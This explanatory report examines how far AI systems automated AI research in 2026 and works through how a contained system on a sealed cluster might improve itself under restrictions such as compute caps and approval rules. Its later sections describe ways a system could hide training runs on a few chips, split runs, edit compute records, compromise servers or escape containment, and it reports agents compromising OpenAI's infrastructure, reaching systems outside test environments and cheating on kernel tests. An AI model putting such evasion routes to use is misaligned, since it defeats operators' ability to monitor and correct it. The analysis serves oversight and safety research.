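Most of the figures measure activity rather than progress. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warned that existing data, mainly benchmark scores, might not reflect how far companies had automated AI research. They proposed tracking other quantities, such as capital's share of research spending, which would rise if companies bought computing time in place of researchers' labour.

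### Claude's share of the work

Anthropic could trace to Claude over 80% of the lines of code merged into its production software in May 2026. This count is conservative because the tracing misses some of Claude's lines, and the untraced lines include code that other programs generated automatically. The company's leaders have put Claude's share at 90% or more, but their figure includes scripts and experimental code.

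In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Claude wrote four fifths of it, but the remaining fifth was still 1.6 times an engineer's entire output in 2024, so most of Claude's code was probably additional to what engineers used to write. Some of it was work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Such fixes are useful, but they may do little to speed up development of the next model. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

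In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index. It uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but Claude had not reached AL5 in any area.

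Anthropic's own models made these ratings from Slack messages and other work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risk and that no standard method exists. The records may also favour Claude, because they include instructions and their results but may omit the researcher's thinking behind the instructions.

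Even an accurate index would not measure how much Claude speeds up research. If the index measured shares of research time, and the 26% that Claude led took no time, research would run only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). Any larger gain would have to come from the tasks that people and Claude do together.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. The number of experiments per researcher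 also reached a record, although OpenAI notes that its computing supply had also grown significantly.

An hour of an agent's work may not be equivalent to an hour of a researcher's. In the six months before the announcement, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Some interventions may only have saved time, but completing many such tasks in a row would be very hard for an agent working alone. If each task independently had a 50% chance of requiring help, an agent would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing ten in a row without any.

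Agents wrote code, gave technical help and monitored training runs, but high-level planning remained a very small part of their output. People still set OpenAI's research priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system.

### Judgement and review

Agents do best when people set the goal and the test, as in Anthropic's task of speeding up a small training program. In April 2026 the company gave agents a more open AI safety problem, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, about ten times the researchers' combined working hours, and used roughly $18,000 of computing. The agents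 designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which is a common weakness of small trials.

Agents did much worse without a fixed score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gave agents the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the unpublished papers rejected both resulting papers. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show that an agent can complete every technical step of a project and still produce research that experts on the question won't accept.

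Anthropic has tried to measure research judgement directly. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed its models only what had happened up to that point, and asked them to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's decision. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

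The trend in the models' success rate is more informative than its level, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a poor decision. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher's decision was strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20% of the time. With success rates of 64% on poor decisions and 20% on strong ones, a model would beat the researcher more than half the time only if over two thirds of the researcher's decisions were poor.

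Human code review is another limit. Anthropic reports that it became a bottleneck once Claude was producing so much code. He et al. found a similar pattern, in which the amount of code doubled and review was the limit. If a change used to take six hours to write and two to review, and AI cuts the writing to six minutes, the whole job becomes 3.8 times faster. If the reviewer then needs four hours because nobody on the team wrote the code, the job is just under twice as fast as before AI.

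AI can take over part of this work as well. Claude now checks every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it can be merged. The company calculated that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai service. Anthropic has also automated most of the monitoring of its agents' behaviour. Mint reports that a monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automatic review, and that around 50 of them reach a person. This monitoring is meant to detect dangerous behaviour and doesn't assess the quality of the agents' research.

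### From faster tasks to faster progress

Researchers report much larger gains in their own work than anyone has measured for a whole company. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. By October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, staff with access to the company's best internal model put the gain at about 12-fold in informal Slack polls, twice what they had reported a few months earlier.

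METR gives such answers little weight. In May, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, its coarse questions and their framing. It added that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers of this kind. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also considered the October polls very weak evidence, partly because speeding up one employee does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

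A much better estimate came on 5 November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay for the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The main conclusion, quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

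Anthropic had published lower estimates. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the public version of its August risk report with a private version that METR read. In public the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In private it put its central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. From one of the indicators in the private version, METR calculated a speedup of 1.97. The main estimates of the year were:

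| Estimate | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August | Less than 2 |
| Private version of the same report | Just below 2, possibly more |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September | At least 1.5, but no sustained doubling due to AI |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, November | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, using other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
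| METR, including all developers' models | 1.4 |

By METR's figure, scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. This is higher than the figure in the Haiku card because METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

The figure of 1.4 for all developers' models is harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. METR also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, which are the tasks where AI is likely to improve fastest.

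Changes other than AI assistance can also speed up progress. Epoch AI found that an earlier acceleration, visible in three of its four measures, seemed to come from models that reason in steps before they answer. These models improved two to three times as fast as others. METR's comparison period includes the months before reasoning models became common, so part of the later difference could be a delayed effect of the shift to these models. METR thinks that causes other than AI assistance played a large role in late 2025.

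It nevertheless guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the overall speed has doubled, AI's contribution would be a speedup of about 1.8-fold. The September system card, which covered only AI's effect, may therefore have been closer to METR's view than the headline figures suggest.

Under Amdahl's law, a 12-fold gain for individuals would produce a 1.8-fold gain for the company if the faster work made up about 48% of the research process. The ceiling would then be 1.9-fold, even if that work became infinitely fast. But a threefold gain on two thirds of the process would also produce a 1.8-fold gain overall, with a threefold ceiling. Nobody can tell how close Anthropic is to its ceiling without knowing which tasks AI speeds up and by how much. The ceiling also rises as AI takes on more kinds of work, which the Automation Index suggests it was doing rapidly.

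Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, accepted that this makes the work harder to verify. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He also promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis. The company was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial reason to appear fast as well as a reason to appear safe. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't judge whether either reason affected the evidence they can see.

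### Naam's and Amodei's readings

Ramez Naam and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, drew nearly opposite conclusions from the evidence available in September. Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* that the feedback from better AI to faster research was still far too weak to cause an intelligence explosion, and he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI was already speeding up progress drastically. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that he urged companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models".

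METR's later findings support Amodei's view of the present speed, at least at his own company and on well-specified tasks. They also suggest that Anthropic had been too cautious in public. According to KSL, METR concluded that the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

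Naam's claim concerns the strength of the loop, and a doubling of speed does not refute it. In the simple model of a laboratory with feedback, people and chips that grow at a steady rate produce steady progress, and the feedback eventually multiplies its pace by

1 / (1 − loop gain)

A loop gain of 0.5 is therefore enough to double the pace, and the calibrated value of 0.6 would multiply it by 2.5. Neither value makes progress accelerate by itself. The formula leaves out the direct effect of larger training runs on the models that do the research, so a given speedup could require an even lower loop gain.

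If the loop gain stays below 1, Anthropic's pace of progress over the next few years should settle at a new, higher level for as long as its staff and computing power keep growing as before. If the loop gain exceeds 1, the pace should keep rising. A single year of faster progress fits either prediction. METR found no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress within 12 months. It has little confidence in that conclusion, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

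Publicly released models are also consistent with Naam's view. thezvi, who expects rapid acceleration, concedes that someone looking only at them could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at the same rate. The unreleased models make sustained acceleration more likely, but the evidence on them covers only a few months and one company.

### Applying the figures to a sealed cluster

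The same formula gives a very different result for a system whose resources don't grow. The formula multiplies the pace that growing resources would sustain, and that pace falls towards zero if the number of chips is fixed and no researchers are added.

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. This is encouraging for a contained system, but computation growing at its earlier rate could still have supplied much of the progress. Suppose that growth in computation and better methods each supplied half of Anthropic's earlier progress. If the total pace then doubled while the contribution from computation stayed the same, better methods would now contribute three times as much as before. A contained system without more chips would at first progress at three quarters of the company's present pace, even if containment removed nothing else.

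Losing human help could matter more. Staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them, and less by working fully autonomously. This fits the index, in which Claude worked under supervision even on the tasks it led. A contained system with helpful operators could keep some of this speedup, but Turchin's boxed AI, working in secret, would have to operate at AL5 in every area. The 2026 figures include no example of that. They may still underestimate what an early human-level system could do, since it could take over the choices that people at Anthropic and OpenAI still make.

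OpenAI's experience also gives some idea of how tighter limits disrupt research. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company temporarily shut down the service it used for training, then restored it with significant restrictions. Computing power used for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their work to fit the restrictions. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its most capable model, Astra, to more secure environments, and over the following week Astra's share of the chips fell by a further 59%. Researchers moved much of that computing power to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. A system alone on a sealed cluster could not move its work to a less restricted model.

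## What containment takes away and what it leaves

OpenAI's restrictions slowed its research but did not stop it. The table below compares the main cases of self-improvement, and one competition in which people did most of the work, and gives the restriction that would have stopped each. The five restrictions considered are no network connection, a fixed computing budget, weights the system cannot change, no training runs without the operators' approval, and human approval of every change.

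| Case and kind of change | Measured gain | Needed from outside | Where it levelled off | Restriction that would stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko: its own rules | 11 valuable new rules in 500 hours of mathematics | Lenat's corrections and redesigns | It found few strong rules | Human approval, if refused |
| Darwin Gödel Machine: harness | Success from 20% to 50% on one benchmark and 14% to 31% on another | Two companies' models; problems with tests | Unclear, because every run ended after 80 versions | No network, if the models run elsewhere; otherwise approval, if refused |
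| AlphaEvolve: a kernel for training Gemini | Kernel 23% faster, training time 1% shorter | An evaluation function | The kernel took only about 5% of training time | No unapproved training runs |
| Sakana AI: kernels | 1.49 times as fast on average, without flawed tasks | Test problems; an outsider who noticed the cheating | The chips' physical limits | Human approval, if refused |
| Autoresearch: a small model's training recipe | Training 1.22 times as fast | A program that Karpathy had already tuned | The second round gained less than the first | No unapproved training runs |
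| NanoGPT speedrun: training recipe, mostly by people | Training 31 times as fast | Papers, new software and 36 contributors | Later records gained little more than 1% each | No unapproved training runs; no network would slow it |
| AlphaZero: weights, by self-play | Overtook the champion chess program in four hours | Thousands of chips; a learning method people designed | Perfect play is the final limit | Unchangeable weights |
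| Absolute Zero: weights, with Python as verifier | Success from 40% to 50% | A model already trained on human text | The smallest model stopped after about 200 steps | Unchangeable weights |
| R-Zero: weights, by voting | Success from 46% to 49% | A model already trained on human text | Round 3, followed by a fall below the starting score | Unchangeable weights |
| J-Zero: weights, with a trained judge | Success from 45% to 54% | A judge that other developers had trained | Still improving after ten rounds | Unchangeable weights |
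| Anthropic in 2026: the whole research process | Progress about 1.9 times as fast | New chips, new data and a large staff | Not by November 2026 | Perhaps none alone, though a fixed computing budget would slow it |

The speedrun has the only multiple above ten, and it started from a basic program.

### What each restriction stops

Cutting the network would have stopped the Darwin Gödel Machine only because its models ran on other companies' computers. A system with its own weights on the cluster wouldn't have this problem. The speedrun depended more on outside knowledge. On a logarithmic scale, techniques taken directly from papers and software libraries account for 55% of its speedup, while ideas invented during the competition account for only 14%. Even so, isolation would hinder a newly trained model little at first and more each year.

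A fixed computing budget slows every change that needs testing, though it stops none immediately. Burtsev argues that more computing power can speed up progress without affecting whether self-improvement sustains itself. If so, a fixed budget would delay a self-sustaining process but not prevent it. This assumes that computing power only affects the pace of research. If extra thinking cannot replace experiments, a fixed budget also weakens the feedback from one improvement to the next, because a more capable model would have no more experiments to learn from than its predecessor.

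A system that cannot change its own weights could still train small separate models, find a better training recipe and recommend it to its operators. A ban on unapproved training runs would stop it from testing the recipe. Neither restriction prevents changes to the harness or to the kernels that run the model.

Human approval slows the system more if it is needed before every experiment than if it is needed only for the changes the system keeps. If a reviewer needs an hour for each decision, approving the 20 or so changes that autoresearch kept takes about 20 hours, while approving all 700 of its experiments in advance takes more than 17 working weeks. Advance approval would slow AlphaEvolve's searches even more, because each search tries thousands of programs and usually installs only one.

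Reviewers also have to understand what they approve. Zhang and colleagues recorded every version of their agent and the version it came from, so people could trace each change, but they warned that repeated self-modification could make an agent's code too complex to oversee. In 2024 an international group of scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) notes that nobody has settled what would make such approval meaningful. For example, an operator who approves every kernel that passes an automatic test adds little to the test.

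Turchin suggests further restrictions. Developers could give the AI values that forbid large changes to itself, install hidden "circuit breakers" that stop it at signs of dangerous activity, encrypt its source code to deny it access, and withhold specialist knowledge about AI design. Withholding that knowledge would be difficult with a language model that can already do AI research, because it learned the knowledge in training. Turchin would still allow low-level changes, which he considers necessary for machine learning. But many of the measured gains came from low-level changes like a better editing tool or a new tile size, so his restrictions would leave much of the self-improvement in the table possible.

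### Assumptions for a worked example

The sealed cluster illustrates what these gains might add up to. The only help its system gets from people is permission to make changes. Suppose the system starts out solving 20% of a set of hard research tasks, the same score the Darwin Gödel Machine started with on SWE-bench. The low figures below are for a system its makers have already tuned well, and the high figures are for one with much more room for improvement. We are also assuming that these figures apply to a large contained system.

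| Assumption | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better kernels speed up the model | 1.01 times | 1.5 times | Gemini's training; Sakana's average without flawed tasks |
| Fewer bits per weight speed up the model | No gain | 2 times | The makers have already done this; 16 bits reduced to 8 with no loss of quality |
| A better harness raises the odds of success | 1.05 times | 4 times | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the Polyglot harness; the main SWE-bench result |
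| The better harness uses more computing per task | No increase | 3 times | An invented figure for a harness that makes three attempts |
| Self-training raises the odds of success | 1.12 times | 1.7 times | R-Zero at its peak; the largest Absolute Zero model |
| A better recipe makes training more efficient | 1.22 times | 2.1 times | Autoresearch; the last ten months of the speedrun |

The low figure for kernels assumes that the code for running the model has as little room for improvement as Gemini's training code, where Google DeepMind (2025) reported a 1% saving. Google Cloud says better scheduling recovered 0.7% of computing resources, but adding this would hardly change the low figure. The example leaves out speculative decoding because it does not raise the total output of fully busy chips.

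### Changes to the harness and low-level code only

In the first version, the operators let the system edit its harness and kernels and choose how many bits to use for each weight, but they forbid all training. Better kernels and shorter weights both speed up every calculation the model makes, so their gains can multiply. Together they make the model between 1.01 and 3 times as fast.

Separately from the speedup, the new harness raises the success rate from 20% to 21% in the low case and to 50% in the high case. The two gains can be combined only by counting tasks solved per day, since both affect that number. In the high case, the system runs three times as fast but uses three times as much computing per task, so it attempts as many tasks a day as before. It solves 50% instead of 20%, a 2.5-fold gain. If the new harness used no extra computing, the gain would be 7.5-fold.

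Even this most generous result is below Turchin's range. By his measure, which compares wins with losses, the gain is at most fourfold, because running faster does not change the odds of solving a given task.

Two of the example's assumptions favour the system. The first is that the model's own calculations take up all the time spent on a task. If running tests takes 40% of the time and doesn't speed up, a model that runs three times as fast completes tasks only 1.7 times as fast. The second is that a harness developed on one kind of task works equally well on others. When Zhang and colleagues took the harness their agent had developed on Polyglot and tried it on SWE-bench, it raised the score only from 20.0% to 24.5%, which multiplied the odds of success by 1.3.

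### The same system with permission to retrain

In the second version, the system may also train itself on the same chips. It can start by adjusting its existing weights in an 18-day run, using problems it has written and checked. If the gains from self-training and the harness are independent, together they multiply the odds of success by up to 6.8 and raise the success rate to as much as 63%. The gains probably overlap, because a model that usually succeeds on its first try benefits less from a harness that gives it three attempts.

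Full retraining uses the better recipe. These estimates assume that a recipe twice as efficient lets a model half the size reach the same ability with half the training compute, and that the smaller model runs twice as fast. With the high figure of 2.1, retraining takes 29 months and the total speedup rises to 6.3-fold. With the low figure of 1.22, retraining takes 49 months. No copy of the system can work on anything else during retraining.

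| Result | Harness and code only | With short self-training | With full retraining as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the model | 1.01 to 3 times | 1.01 to 3 times | 1.2 to 6.3 times |
| Success rate, from 20% | 21% to 50% | 23% to 63% | 23% to 63% |
| Odds of success | 1.05 to 4 times | 1.2 to 6.8 times | 1.2 to 6.8 times |
| Tasks solved per day, if the high-case harness triples computing per task | 1.05 to 2.5 times | 1.15 to 3.1 times | 1.4 to 6.6 times |
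| Tasks solved per day, if the harness uses no extra computing | 1.05 to 7.5 times | 1.15 to 9.4 times | 1.4 to 20 times |
| Training time | None | 18 days | 29 to 49 months, plus 18 days |

Only the most favourable combination passes tenfold, and it would need another 50-fold gain to reach 1,000-fold. That combination may also count some gains twice, because part of the speedrun's progress came from faster kernels and lower precision, which the example already includes.

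Full retraining may not be worth the wait. In the high case, it makes an already improved system 2.1 times as productive, but the system loses 29 months of work and would then need another 26 months to make up the lost output. Turchin describes an "optimization trap", in which an AI finds further self-improvement so attractive that it never returns to the problem it was meant to solve. The system in the sealed cluster could fall into this trap if it began each round of retraining as soon as it finished the last.

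It could instead use the better recipe to train a more capable model of the original size. This would take the full five years and add 1.3 to 4.7 points on the Epoch index, if better recipes help as much as extra computation has in the past. A gain of 4.7 points is less than a third of the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8.

Harder tasks leave more room for improvement. A system that solves 20% of its tasks can raise its success rate at most fivefold. But if it solves only one task in 1,000, raising the odds of success 6.8-fold raises the success rate by almost the same factor. With the 6.3-fold speedup as well, the system would solve about 43 times as many of these tasks per day, though still fewer than one in a hundred of those it attempts.

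The example also leaves out compounding beyond any feedback already in the measured gains. With the estimated loop gain of 0.6, the 2.1-fold gain in training efficiency would lead to a further 1.6-fold gain, but only after another 18 months of retraining. After many rounds, the total efficiency gain would approach 6.4-fold, and the most generous figure for tasks solved per day would rise from 20 to about 60. But the loop gain comes from a company whose researchers choose what to try next. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that AI might get better at AI research benchmarks without improving as much at broader, economically useful work. A contained system would be especially likely to improve in this narrow way, because the tasks it can check itself are mostly in programming and mathematics.

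### UberTool and the case for isolation

In a series of blog posts in late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how far a closed group can improve its own tools. The posts are collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson imagined a company called UberTool with a set of tools that help improve one another. It sells a few minor patents but keeps its main improvements secret, using each generation of tools to build the next. Once its costs are low enough, it plans to emerge and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what could convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of success.

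He accepted that tools can improve one another in this way. If each tool greatly helps the next and the cycle is short, progress can be rapid for a while. But he argued that such periods usually end quickly, and that no more than three in human history have had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth.

Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team developed a working system, and in 1968 he demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents to a thousand computer professionals. Yet the team did not become extraordinarily productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up.

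Hanson argued that a useful tool depends on thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He didn't think Engelbart had missed some crucial idea. In an earlier essay, *Dreams of Autarky*, he had criticised futurists for expecting space colonies, factories and AI systems to be far more self-sufficient than anything in the modern economy. He wrote that small isolated groups become more capable over time but remain far behind small groups that trade with the rest of the world.

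Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have outpaced the world, but gave a different reason. Engelbart's tools made it easier to edit and share text, but the hard part of inventing better tools still happened in people's brains, which the tools could not change. If Engelbart expected a 20% gain in productivity but overestimated tenfold how much of the work of writing went into struggling with the typewriter, the actual gain would be 2%. Even if a 50% gain led to further gains of 10% and then 1%, the total gain would be only about 67%.

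Yudkowsky also argued that a group can compound only the progress it produces itself. If UberTool makes 1% of the advances it uses and buys the rest, a 50% improvement in its own research speeds up its overall progress by only 0.5%. It would still get its computers from chip makers and its electricity from a power company, and its own research could not improve either.

He thought the result could be different if UberTool were itself a mind. An AI could take over more and more of the intellectual work that outsiders had done, and its improvements to itself could then affect that work. He made a similar point about factories. A modern computer sent back to 1950 would not let its owner take over the world, because nobody could build the chip factories it depends on. A machine that could make all of its own parts might, but one that made 99% of itself would still have to wait for the last 1%,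 which could be an expensive computer chip.

An early human-level system on a sealed cluster is somewhere between these positions. It does its own programming and much of its own research, so the argument about Engelbart's users does not apply to it. But it cannot make chips, and a cluster that tests only a few recipes a year is a poor substitute for a large research community. The speedrun supports Hanson, because so much of its progress came from papers and software that outsiders had written. The worked example is also closer to his view, since most measured gains are well below tenfold. But the example does not refute Yudkowsky, because his argument concerns a mind that can replace nearly all the outside work, and none of the measured systems could do that.

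### Upgrades from the developers

Hanson's argument also suggests that developers would be reluctant to keep a useful system fully isolated. If connected systems remain far more capable, developers have a strong reason to give a contained one new chips, recent papers and better models. They would then be supplying the outside resources it depends on, even if it stayed disconnected from the network.

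Self-improvement could look stronger than it is if gains from added chips or a new model are counted as the system's own. Suppose a system builds a new harness that lets it solve 2.5 times as many tasks a day, and its developers then double the number of chips. The total gain is fivefold, but the system produced only the 2.5-fold gain. A new model can contribute more than the system's own changes, as one did on the Polyglot benchmark in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment.

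Upgrades can also restart progress that has levelled off. Doubling the sealed cluster's chips would halve retraining time, and a new model might find changes that the old one missed. To learn how much a contained system can do alone, its developers would have to go months without upgrading it and accept that competing systems would move ahead.

### Monitoring computing power

Training is the easiest part of self-improvement for operators to detect, because it uses so much computing power. Based on a two-day workshop of 20 experts, Clymer and colleagues recommend that AI companies be able to detect serious misuse of computing power by their own AI agents, including unauthorised training runs. The suggested measures include monitoring, limits on computing power for experiments, and a plan for restricting or shutting down agents after suspicious activity.

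They want these tools in place by the time AI does most of a company's internal research and engineering. They consider a company to be at that point if giving up AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers.

On the sealed cluster, the operators would certainly notice an 18-day run that occupied every chip. Hiding the run on 50 of the 1,000 chips would stretch it to a year. On those 50 chips, a trial with a thousandth of the original compute would take about five weeks, and 700 five-minute experiments like those in autoresearch would take little more than an hour.

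A limit on the size of each run would therefore block retraining but allow many small experiments. The operators would also need to limit the total across runs, because a system could divide a long run into short pieces and save its progress between them. Neither limit would do much to prevent changes to the harness, because testing 80 new versions would take less than two days and every test would look like ordinary use. Clymer and colleagues want companies to monitor large amounts of ordinary use too, but the operators would still have to distinguish self-improvement from the work they had assigned.

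They also warn that an AI system might use computing time meant for experiments to do unmonitored research, or compromise the company's servers so that its developers no longer know what code is running. They recommend controls that can withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them, unless there is strong evidence that the AI is trustworthy. For example, a record of computing time is of little use if the monitored system can edit it. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest giving self-improving agents a component that can evaluate the rest of the agent and halt it, and that the agent cannot modify.

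Clymer and colleagues recommend stronger security before AI agents can rapidly improve, with little computing power and little human help, enough to cause a catastrophe. They define "rapidly" as within about a year, and "little human help" as no more than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills. Their definition of "little computing power" is much looser than Turchin's idea of a cheap change, allowing up to 100 times the computation that leading developers use for training. If the model on the sealed cluster were a leading one, the cluster would need 500 years to perform that much computation.

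Clymer and colleagues describe two ways AI might improve this rapidly. AI agents could keep improving their own algorithms, or a model could keep producing better training data for itself. Limits on training runs would restrict both. They are highly uncertain whether either would lead to rapid improvement, and say that AI may never reach this threshold.

Operators might also try to detect self-improvement from its results, but this is harder. According to Burtsev, a self-sustaining process can start so slowly that it looks like an ordinary acceleration. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to notice when progress levels off, but not to know whether a gradual improvement will continue. By contrast, operators can set limits on computing power in advance, without having to predict how capable the system will become.

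These limits depend on the system staying where its operators put it. In 2026, AI agents at several companies reached systems outside their intended test environments, so containment in practice is partial. Clymer and colleagues recommend security strong enough to stop AI systems from copying their own software out, because an escaped system could acquire resources and continue to improve for months before it became extremely dangerous. Outside containment, it would no longer have a fixed computing budget, and nobody would have to approve its training runs.
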